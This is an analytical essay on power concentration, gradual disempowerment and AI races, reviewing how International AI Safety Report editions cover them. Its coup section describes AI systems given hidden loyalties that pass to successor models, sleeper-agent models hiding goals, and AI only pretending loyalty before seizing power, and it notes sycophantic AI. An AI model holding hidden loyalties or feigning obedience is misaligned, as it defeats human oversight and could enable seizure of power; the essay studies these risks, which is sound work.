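| Subject | What the 2026 edition reports | The point it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Leading companies have more capable systems than the public can use | Outside researchers struggle to check the companies' work |
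| Computer chips | One company may own 10% to 40% of the AI chips in the world's data centres | Chip shortages probably won't stop AI models from growing before 2030 |
| Government data | AI that analyses huge amounts of data could enable surveillance and social control | Tools that make society more resilient can also do harm |
| Income | AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital | Automation could increase inequality |
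| Tampering | Someone could hide code in an AI system that gives them unauthorised control | The definition of a security term |

The minister may have had some of these passages in mind, but together they don't amount to a review of the subject. The estimate about chips, for example, appears in the 2026 edition as part of a technical explanation of why AI progress can continue. A section on power would discuss what a company could do with up to two-fifths of the world's AI chips.

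The section on loss of control doesn't cover power concentration either. Bengio and colleagues mention that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control. But their definition requires that no one control the AI, so a system that obeyed a dictator would not count.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The most detailed account of how AI could concentrate political power is probably Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

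The argument starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do even where the constitution doesn't. For example, the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

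AI could remove this limit by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. The replacement could begin without anyone planning a coup. Forethought expects armies to automate because they fear falling behind their rivals, and governments to automate because they want cheaper or better services. Some leaders might also prefer AI systems to employees who argue with them.

A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but developers could build an AI system to be loyal to one person from the start. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, while others insist that they obey the law. The developers, in a hurry, include both rules without settling which takes priority. Years later, the robots might obey an illegal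 order from the commander-in-chief.

Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct the AI systems that by then do its research to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty. Those models could pass it on to the models they help design, and eventually to systems that the army buys. If AI had replaced all the company's human researchers, there might be no employee who knew about the plan and could report it. Forethought points out that researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

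Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading project might improve its models much faster than its competitors, and its executives or government officials could keep the best ones for themselves, perhaps citing security. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the brain. A leader with that much help would have better political strategy, propaganda and legal advice than any opponent. Exclusive access would also make the other routes easier, since the same systems could work out how to plant a loyalty that nobody else would find.

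These steps also explain why the result might last. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government needs the people who take part in them. A government that no longer needed those people could ignore them, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the takeover. This is the main reason to treat an AI-enabled coup as more serious than an ordinary one, which often leads to another coup a few years later.

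Forethought thinks the danger would be greater if one project were far ahead, but would exist even if several companies had similar models. Its argument also doesn't depend on whether developers learn to control AI reliably. Someone could use reliable control to make AI loyal to a small group, but even without it, a plotter might seize power with AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and then lose that power to the systems.

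It does need AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for taking power. The scenarios about loyalty also need governments and armies to rely on AI more than any do today. In April 2025, Forethought described the necessary capabilities as far beyond those of AI at the time. Capabilities have advanced quickly since then, so the limited reliance of governments and armies on AI now seems the better objection.

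Automated forces also might not end up loyal to one person. Buying thousands of military robots involves ministers, generals, lawyers and engineers, and many of them would notice a rule that put one person above the law. The people AI was about to replace would still have their jobs and bargaining power during the argument over that rule. Forethought replies that a determined leader may win such arguments one at a time, each on grounds of efficiency or security. A plotter also wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

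Much then depends on whether inspectors could tell whom an AI system would obey in a crisis. The 2026 edition gives some reason to doubt that they could, though it doesn't discuss this in connection with coups. It reports that researchers often can't trace how a model arrives at an output, and that models trained to give false information have continued to do so despite safety measures. Nobody can yet promise that an audit would find a well-hidden loyalty, though it could find a badly hidden one.

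Forethought gives no probability for a coup, but it calls the risk significant if nobody acts and thinks precautions could make it very low. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, let independent groups check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to their best systems with several outside bodies. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person controls enough of it to take over. Most of these precautions would be useful even if the full scenario never became possible.

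### AI Now's account of corporate power

The AI Now Institute is an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. In its report *Artificial Power* (2025), Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies already have too much power, whatever their future models can do. The largest companies own the cloud services that smaller developers need, hold enormous amounts of data, and can add AI to products that billions of people already use. Many of their apparent competitors depend on them for money and computing power.

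AI Now is also concerned with people who never chose to use AI. An employer may use it to monitor staff, or a public agency may use it to decide who gets help, and the person affected often has no way to object. In this account, power is already passing, without a coup, from workers and citizens to the companies that sell AI and the institutions that buy it.

Forethought and AI Now both think the danger comes from the people who own or command AI, rather than from criminals who misuse it or AI systems that escape human control. Both consider it dangerous for a few companies to control the most important systems. Both are also suspicious of appeals to international rivalry. Forethought fears that such appeals could lead armies to adopt AI before it is safe, and AI Now thinks companies use them to avoid regulation.

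AI Now and Forethought even have compatible views of labour. AI Now recommends that workers organise to resist harmful uses of AI. Forethought's argument about cooperation helps explain why this can work, because an institution that needs its workers has to listen to them. The argument also implies that organising will work only for a limited time, since workers whom AI could fully replace would have much less to bargain with.

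Forethought and AI Now disagree most about superhuman AI. Forethought's scenarios depend on it, while AI Now regards talk of it as part of the problem, because the promise of a world-changing machine helps companies attract investment and put off awkward questions. AI Now wants to reduce the companies' power through strict rules, competition policy and public pressure. Forethought also wants regulation, but relies more on companies to constrain themselves and audit their own models.

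Evidence for AI Now's account is easier to collect, because researchers can already study market shares and the treatment of workers. But it doesn't establish Forethought's conclusion, because many companies have dominated their markets for decades without trying to take over a government. The evidence can still show how many people would have to agree before someone could misuse the most capable AI, and whether that number is falling.

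### Who controls the leading models in 2026

Sceptics mainly respond to worries about concentrated power by arguing that competition prevents any one company from getting too far ahead, that open-weight models give everyone else access to similar capabilities, and that existing institutions can restrain both companies and governments. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on each argument, but none of it tests the coup argument directly.

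Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best models that companies sell. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year in early 2026. By 3 December, it was about three months for the best Chinese open-weight model and about six for the best American one, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The gap was larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

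These figures are good evidence that a company could not keep the capabilities of a published model to itself for long. They are less reassuring about a crisis, in which a three-month lead might be enough. Having access to a model also doesn't mean being able to use it on a large scale. In 2025 Bengio noted that one of the best open-weight models of the time could fit on a USB stick. Running a million copies of it would still require data centres. And if an army had bought robots loyal to one person, they would still obey that person even if everyone had free access to a good chatbot.

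Open-weight models may not reduce market concentration either. Bengio listed this as an open question in 2025, because the effect may differ between companies that train models and companies that build products with them. Free models could help thousands of small businesses while the same few large companies continued to supply the computing power.

Comparisons of public models also leave out companies' unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. The real gap between the companies and everyone else is therefore greater than three months, though outsiders don't know by how much.

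This partly supports Forethought's concern about exclusive access. At least two rival companies have such models, and the Axios report contains no sign that executives have used them for political purposes or hidden them from their own staff. The public knows about the models partly because worried employees talked, and Forethought fears that automation would remove this kind of human check.

The report also shows that preventing misuse can conflict with preventing the concentration of power. Keeping a dangerous model inside a company may prevent criminals from using it, but it leaves the model's benefits and powers with a small group. Releasing it would spread both the power and the danger. Giving several independent bodies access, as Forethought proposes, is a compromise that would work only if those bodies were in fact independent and could keep the model secure.

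One existing check on AI companies is the American government, which showed in June 2026 that it could overrule a leading one. An executive order that month set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, though the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

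These events are evidence that AI companies are still within the reach of the state, but they also show that a few officials can decide who gets to use the most advanced AI. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are applying the same standard to every company. The events aren't evidence of a plan to seize power, but government control over companies only partly addresses the concentration of power if nobody can check the officials who exercise it.

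Control within the companies can also be concentrated. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would give the new shareholders almost no say, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust, whose members may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing this control, but they lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

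Voting rules like these show who can make a company's decisions, which is different from political power. The trust may restrain the founders, although the company can amend the trust's powers. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes wouldn't obviously help, since most would presumably care more about profits than about preventing coups. The rules still matter for AI Now's argument because they determine how many people have to agree before a company changes what its models will and won't do, which in this case could be very few.

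Competition is harder to assess as a safeguard. Several companies are close to the frontier, so no single executive controls all the best models. That makes exclusive access less likely, but it does little to prevent secret loyalties, because a company doesn't need a monopoly to sell a compromised system to a government. Competition can also make every company rush. It would be a stronger safeguard if governments bought from several suppliers and tested each supplier's systems with tools that the other suppliers had not built.

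### Whether the coverage was adequate

The 2025 edition covered market concentration reasonably well but power concentration inadequately. Its single sentence on censorship and control is too little to help a government decide whether to worry and about whom.

The 2026 edition did worse, dropping the section on markets without adding anything about power in its place. Yet power concentration fits the edition's own definition of emerging risks better than some of the topics it kept, because the danger would come from frontier AI and is uncertain but could be extremely severe. Active loss of control also fits that description, and the edition gave it eight pages.

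Bengio and colleagues had enough material for a short section explaining the coup argument and how little anyone knew about its likelihood. The argument had been public since April 2025 and *Artificial Power* since that summer, and the 2026 edition itself reports that companies keep stronger models for internal use. The strongest defence of the omission is timing, since the government's intervention in model releases and the disclosure of Anthropic's voting rules came after the report's December 2025 cutoff for evidence.

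A section on power concentration might not have belonged under systemic risks. A coup is a deliberate act, so in the International AI Safety Report's terms it looks more like malicious use. Bengio described it that way in 2025, in a chapter on systemic risks. The corporate power that concerns AI Now fits the systemic category much better, because it grows as more people and institutions depend on the same companies. Each chapter's writers could easily leave power concentration out, assuming that it belonged in the other chapter.

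Putting coups under malicious use would also have exposed a gap in that chapter. It deals mainly with criminals, hackers and propagandists, and AI developers control many of the safeguards against them, such as filtering a model's answers or closing a user's account. These safeguards would be much less useful against a chief executive or head of state with the authority to switch them off.

A better section could have divided the risk into parts, as the section on loss of control did. Researchers could track how far internal models are ahead of public ones, count the people who must approve a change to a model's instructions, and record how many suppliers an army uses. A government could use these measures to see whether it was becoming easier for a few people to act without anyone else's consent, though not to calculate the probability of a coup.

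## Gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers worry that people could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer steer the economy, their culture or the state. Unlike a coup carried out with AI, which would leave at least one person in charge, this slower process might leave nobody in charge. It could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying anyone.

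### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people give it up. People may delegate decisions that nobody can properly check, or trust AI systems so much that they stop checking their outputs. For example, a bank employee who approves every loan an AI system recommends still has the authority to refuse one, but no longer uses it. Competition adds to the problem because a bank that examines each application by hand may lose customers to one that uses AI to answer in seconds.

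That edition gave passive loss of control one paragraph and part of a diagram before turning to active loss, which researchers discuss more often. It also listed passive scenarios among the gaps in the evidence. It classified passive loss under malfunctions, which is odd because every AI system involved could be working as its developers intended.

The 2026 report mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote, which refers readers to the section on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say that section "partly" discusses similar scenarios. This is accurate, since it covers society-wide effects in a few sentences of a passage on missing evidence. One sentence mentions an argument that people whose judgement has declined might be unable to oversee AI in critical sectors. The passage ends by calling such possibilities "highly speculative".

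*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Under this test, people could be numerous, prosperous and formally in charge and still be disempowered. Delegating to AI does not by itself mean losing control. A hospital that relies on AI, for example, has not lost control if its doctors could take over again tomorrow.

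### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most influential version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced.

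AI could weaken the economy's need for people as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be little other work to move to. People would then lose their wages and, with them, much of their power as customers. Employers would have further reasons to switch to AI, because they can copy an AI system in minutes and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Young people might also stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would make the switch harder to reverse.

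The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one going even after its followers are gone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of AI helping to keep a pattern alive. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same character with little prompting. The harm so far is minor.

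The closest comparison for the state is with countries that live on oil. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its citizens much, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. These countries, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to be less responsive to ordinary people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. If AI also ran the police and the army, protest would be much less effective, and fewer officers could refuse an order.

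Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not correct an unhealthy economy, and voters may not correct either, because the economy can also influence the state and voters. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

### An example: lorry drivers

Suppose self-driving lorries replace a country's drivers. The drivers lose their wages and their power to empty the supermarkets by striking. The haulage companies let AI systems set prices, choose routes and pick suppliers, because companies whose managers review these decisions keep losing contracts.

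Culture changes next. Drivers no longer meet at depots and union branches, where they used to exchange news and organise, and many now get their news from an AI assistant. The industry pays for large numbers of cheap AI-made videos that make human drivers seem dangerous and old-fashioned. After some years, few voters want human drivers back.

Meanwhile, the treasury has replaced the drivers' income tax with a tax on the companies' profits. Ministers now have more reason to listen to the companies than to the former drivers, who live on benefits. When the companies ask for looser rules so they can automate the warehouses too, the government agrees, and the warehouse workers also lose their jobs and influence, with fewer allies than the drivers had.

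A generous government might raise the drivers' benefits. That would help them, but it would also make them dependent on a state they have less influence over than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes people rely more on politics.

A country could survive AI replacing the workers in one industry, such as trucking. The drivers could retrain, and other workers would still pay taxes and be able to strike. The argument depends on AI replacing workers across most of the economy, which would require it to become better and cheaper than people at almost everything. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but gradually lose influence. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. The step from the first outcome to the second is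 the most speculative part of the paper.

### Whether ownership and votes would outlast work

People who stop earning wages may still receive income from companies they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems did all the work, the income would by default go to the companies' human owners. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. People with money would still decide what was worth producing, including which films and news to pay for.

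But owners do not always keep control. Wilbin quotes David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-writers, on the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings similarly kept their title but lost their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* for much the same point. However, the aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, so the comparison shows that a particular elite can lose its position, not that everyone can.

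The rough notes acknowledge that ownership is also very unequal. A lorry driver with a small pension fund would have little say in an economy where income came mainly from dividends. So the objection is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but it does little to rule out that most of them might. The notes conclude that the likelier result is extreme concentration of power, reached without anyone having to seize it. They estimate that scenarios in which everybody loses, even though developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is one person's guess after a couple of days' work.

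Votes may be a better safeguard than property, because everyone has a vote. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in most democracies court them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on oil money doesn't always make a government ignore its citizens. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and police, and pensioners live among people who work. No country has tested whether voting rights last when the state needs hardly anyone. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions should be in place before the money arrives.

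### Whether people could notice and respond

AI might also make people better at supervising institutions. An AI adviser could read every bill for a citizen and explain whom it would hurt. The notes argue that political leaders and chief executives would also have truthful advisers, who would warn them if they were about to lose control, and that there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal. Kulveit and colleagues like the idea of AI delegates that represent people's interests, so their disagreement with the notes is mainly about whether people would get such tools and use them.

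The notes describe a scenario in which companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks, and most customers prefer it. Truthful AI advisers stay on the market, but their warnings sound like insults, and the people who listen to them gradually fall behind competitors who don't. This seems plausible for consumers, but less so for a president with an intelligence service.

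The notes also include an argument that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-designed AI might govern their affairs better while respecting their wishes. This is a fair objection to treating all delegation as a loss, but much depends on whether people could take the decisions back if the AI turned out to be less well designed than they thought.

Other sceptics doubt that the change would come quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend similarly on how fast organisations change. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, so institutions would still need human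 workers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend an updated version of this view. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will remain the bottleneck. They reject the assumption that superintelligence would sweep institutions aside, and they criticise people who want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could speed up testing.

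The evidence on adoption partly supports both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. But reported use in the United States varied by sector, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Using a chatbot at work is also very different from giving it control over the company's decisions.

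Slow adoption would give people time, which is an advantage over a sudden takeover. As the notes point out, people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and could use AI to help solve it. But slow adoption doesn't refute the argument, which is about a gradual process. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are largely people, such as officials who review applications and professionals who insist on their own standards, and competition would put pressure on them. A reform that sped up drug approval by having AI review the trials could be good for patients and still remove some of the people whose agreement a drug company needs. Reformers would have to decide case by case which delays are useless and which give someone a chance to say no.

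Perhaps the best objection is the sociological one, that people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, whose hypothesis of accumulating harms is similarly gradual. Jedlička argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. The drivers in the example would probably have blocked the motorways long before they had all lost their jobs. Jedlička expects conflict over AI, perhaps severe, to begin before the most advanced systems arrive.

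Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice their loss of influence and organise against it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that countries which held back on AI would fall behind others. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their arguments give reasons resistance could fail, but don't show that it would. Resistance would be easiest at the start, while institutions still needed people, so the order of events matters a great deal, and neither side has a model that can predict it.

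### Individual skills and collective influence

The experiments in the 2026 edition's autonomy section concern how well individuals think and decide when they use AI. This is a narrower subject than gradual disempowerment, though the experiments are sometimes easy to mistake for evidence of it.

The best-known finding is the 6% fall in doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI. This is a fall in percentage points, which Bengio and colleagues don't specify. In the underlying study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors at Polish colonoscopy centres working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The relative decline was about a fifth, much larger than "6% lower" suggests. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to AI at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some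 of the change.

The experiment with 2,784 participants did use random assignment. People labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort or when they liked AI. This is good evidence that people can be careless supervisors, but it doesn't show that they became worse at the task itself.

Another study, of 666 people, linked heavy use of AI tools with lower scores for critical thinking. But participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

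To conclude from these findings that a society has lost control, one would have to show that the effects last, occur in many professions, and aren't offset by institutions. A hospital could offset them, for example, by having its doctors work without AI one day a week. Even evidence of all three would not address the main argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which is about bargaining power. A doctor could keep every skill and still lose influence if the hospital no longer needed doctors, as with the lorry drivers in the example, who hadn't become worse at driving.

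The experiments are more useful as a test of the sceptics' replies. If human work will consist of controlling AI, people need to be good at catching its mistakes. These studies suggest that many are not, at least when checking is tedious and they trust the system.

### What the labour share can and can't show

Gradual loss of human influence is a society-wide risk, so it has to be measured across society. The most obvious measure is the share of income that goes to workers, which one would expect to fall if the economy relied less on people. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for employees came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). That year was on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half.

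The 2026 figure covers only employees, while the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that workers have lost ten points since the paper came out.

The record low is still notable, but it could have many causes. Tariffs increase the part of national income that goes to the government. Companies with little competition can raise their prices without raising pay. Equipment that wears out quickly, such as computer chips, increases the part of income that goes to replacing it. AI itself could lower workers' share of income without replacing any workers, if the boom in data centres made chip companies very profitable. The national studies in the 2026 edition found no relationship between AI and overall employment, which also gives some reason to doubt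 that replaced workers explain much of the fall.

Even if measured perfectly, labour's share would be a poor indicator of human control. It could be low in a country that paid generous dividends to citizens who firmly controlled their government, and high in one that paid large salaries to managers who approved whatever an AI system proposed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest several other measurements, though each has its own problems.

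| Measurement | What a change might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | The economy needs people's work less | Tariffs, market power, faster-wearing equipment |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers have handed over authority | Companies may count decisions differently |
| Popular content made mainly by people | People have less part in shaping culture | Much content mixes human and AI work |
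| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can no longer follow the law | Laws can get longer without any help from AI |

None of these indicators measures whether people could take back control. That would require a practical test. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too much on AI. A government could run similar drills in a tax office or an electricity grid, checking how often officials overrule the AI and whether the service keeps running when someone switches the AI off. If a ministry could no longer pass such a test, that would be far better evidence of passive loss of control than a fall in the labour share.

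### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies began to argue publicly about how much to hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, describes a debate about whether humans should willingly step aside. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

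Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

The dispute shows that passive loss of control is no longer a subject only for specialists. It isn't evidence that such a loss is happening, because the statements were about what people ought to do and came from competitors with reasons to make each other look bad.

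All three leaders publicly agreed that people should stay in charge. But Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that whether machines should govern people is a separate question from whether they should do more of people's work, analysis and decision-making. The argument about gradual loss of influence is that handing over more of these tasks can lead to machines governing people without anyone choosing it. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its code in September. The company's staff can still decide what Claude works on, so this is delegation rather than loss of control. However, a promise to keep humans in charge doesn't guarantee that they will still understand what they oversee.

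### How the editions should have treated it

The 2025 edition's brief treatment is easy to excuse, since *Gradual Disempowerment* came out the same month and the edition at least acknowledged that researchers had neglected passive loss of control.

The 2026 edition followed a further year of discussion. "Highly speculative" fairly describes the worst outcomes, but it fits the early steps much less well. The edition itself reports that people over-rely on automated advice, that AI may shift income from workers to owners, and that competition encourages companies to adopt AI before they have assessed it properly. These findings are in different sections, and no section discusses what could happen if all three continued together.

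The report's writing group included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, as well as Kapoor and Bommasani, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They could have set out their disagreements, as the edition did for active loss of control, where some experts consider human extinction plausible and others do not. Two or three pages would have been enough to explain that the dispute depends on whether ownership and votes would protect people whose work nobody needed, and whether institutions would adapt in time. Governments could then have started to check which of their essential services can still run without AI, which would be worth knowing even if the sceptics are right.

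## AI arms races

An AI arms race is a competition between companies or states in which each accepts more risk to avoid falling behind. All three editions of the International AI Safety Report discuss this pressure, but none lists it as a systemic risk. They treat it as one reason other risks are hard to manage. That makes sense if a race only makes other harms more likely, but not if it can do serious harm by itself.

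### Risk or risk factor

Bengio defined risk in 2025 as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Fog is a risk factor for car crashes because it makes them more likely, but it injures no one unless there is a crash.

An AI race can be dangerous in itself, or it can be only a risk factor that makes other dangers more likely. One way to tell is to ask whether the race would still be dangerous if every other danger were gone. If two companies rush rival chatbots to market, and neither chatbot malfunctions or helps a criminal, the race does little harm beyond some lost money and sleep, so it is only a risk factor. But if two hostile countries buy thousands of autonomous drones, each government may fear that the other will strike first, and in a crisis one of them might attack for that reason, even if every drone works as designed.

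The label affects how much a government can learn from the report. In the 2026 edition, every listed risk has a section of several pages covering the evidence, recent developments, research gaps and difficulties for policymakers, but competition between developers or states has two paragraphs.

### Where each edition puts competition

The 2024 report listed competition as one of four "societal risk factors" at the end of its chapter on risks. Bengio warned of a "race to the bottom", in which companies develop AI as fast as possible and spend too little on safety and ethics. The only race between countries in that passage was over regulation, where governments might try to attract AI companies with lax rules.

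The 2025 edition moved the subject to the chapter on risk management and explained the economics in more detail. Models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so the company with the best one can quickly win a large market. This gives companies a strong incentive to skip tests if doing so could put them in the lead. Bengio compared this to the early airlines, some of which had thin profit margins and cut corners on safety to keep fares low. But direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety were lacking, and Bengio noted that a company might also lose customers by releasing risky products.

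That edition included both companies and nation states in its definition of a race to the bottom. It also warned that governments might do less about AI's risks if they thought caution would put them at an international disadvantage.

The International AI Safety Report began treating competition as a "market failure" in 2026, meaning a situation where companies' incentives differ from what would be best for society. Bengio and colleagues say that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. They briefly add that governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, and may avoid safety measures that could slow them down if other countries aren't adopting similar ones. The term fits companies better than governments, since an army that rushes an AI system into service isn't competing for customers.

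### A model of a race

The standard explanation of how racing could lead to disaster comes from a simple game theory model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. In 2024, Bengio cited a later version of the paper to support the point that a developer might struggle to adopt strict safety standards alone.

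Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

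Two other numbers describe the race. The first, enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The second, µ, is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

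Suppose two teams have enmity 1, µ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with safety at 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. On a scale where success is worth 1, that extra percentage point is worth about 0.009 to the team, because the project has a 90% chance of succeeding. The lower safety also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

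The gain from cutting safety shrinks as safety falls. When both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, the gain equals the loss, and neither team can do better by changing its own level. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster there is 50%. If both teams had kept their safety at 1, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no chance of disaster.

The most surprising result is that more information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams know everything. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weak teams take the most risk. If both teams know everything, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. The table shows the formulas' results when one feature of the example changes.

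| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ rises to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams helps in every column, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually makes things worse, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

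These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a single prize, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, that all the teams are equally hostile, and that safety always costs speed. In reality, an AI company can finish second and still make a lot of money, and some safety work also makes products more reliable, which customers like. Both facts weaken the incentive to take risks. However, the model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, as some governments might in a war.

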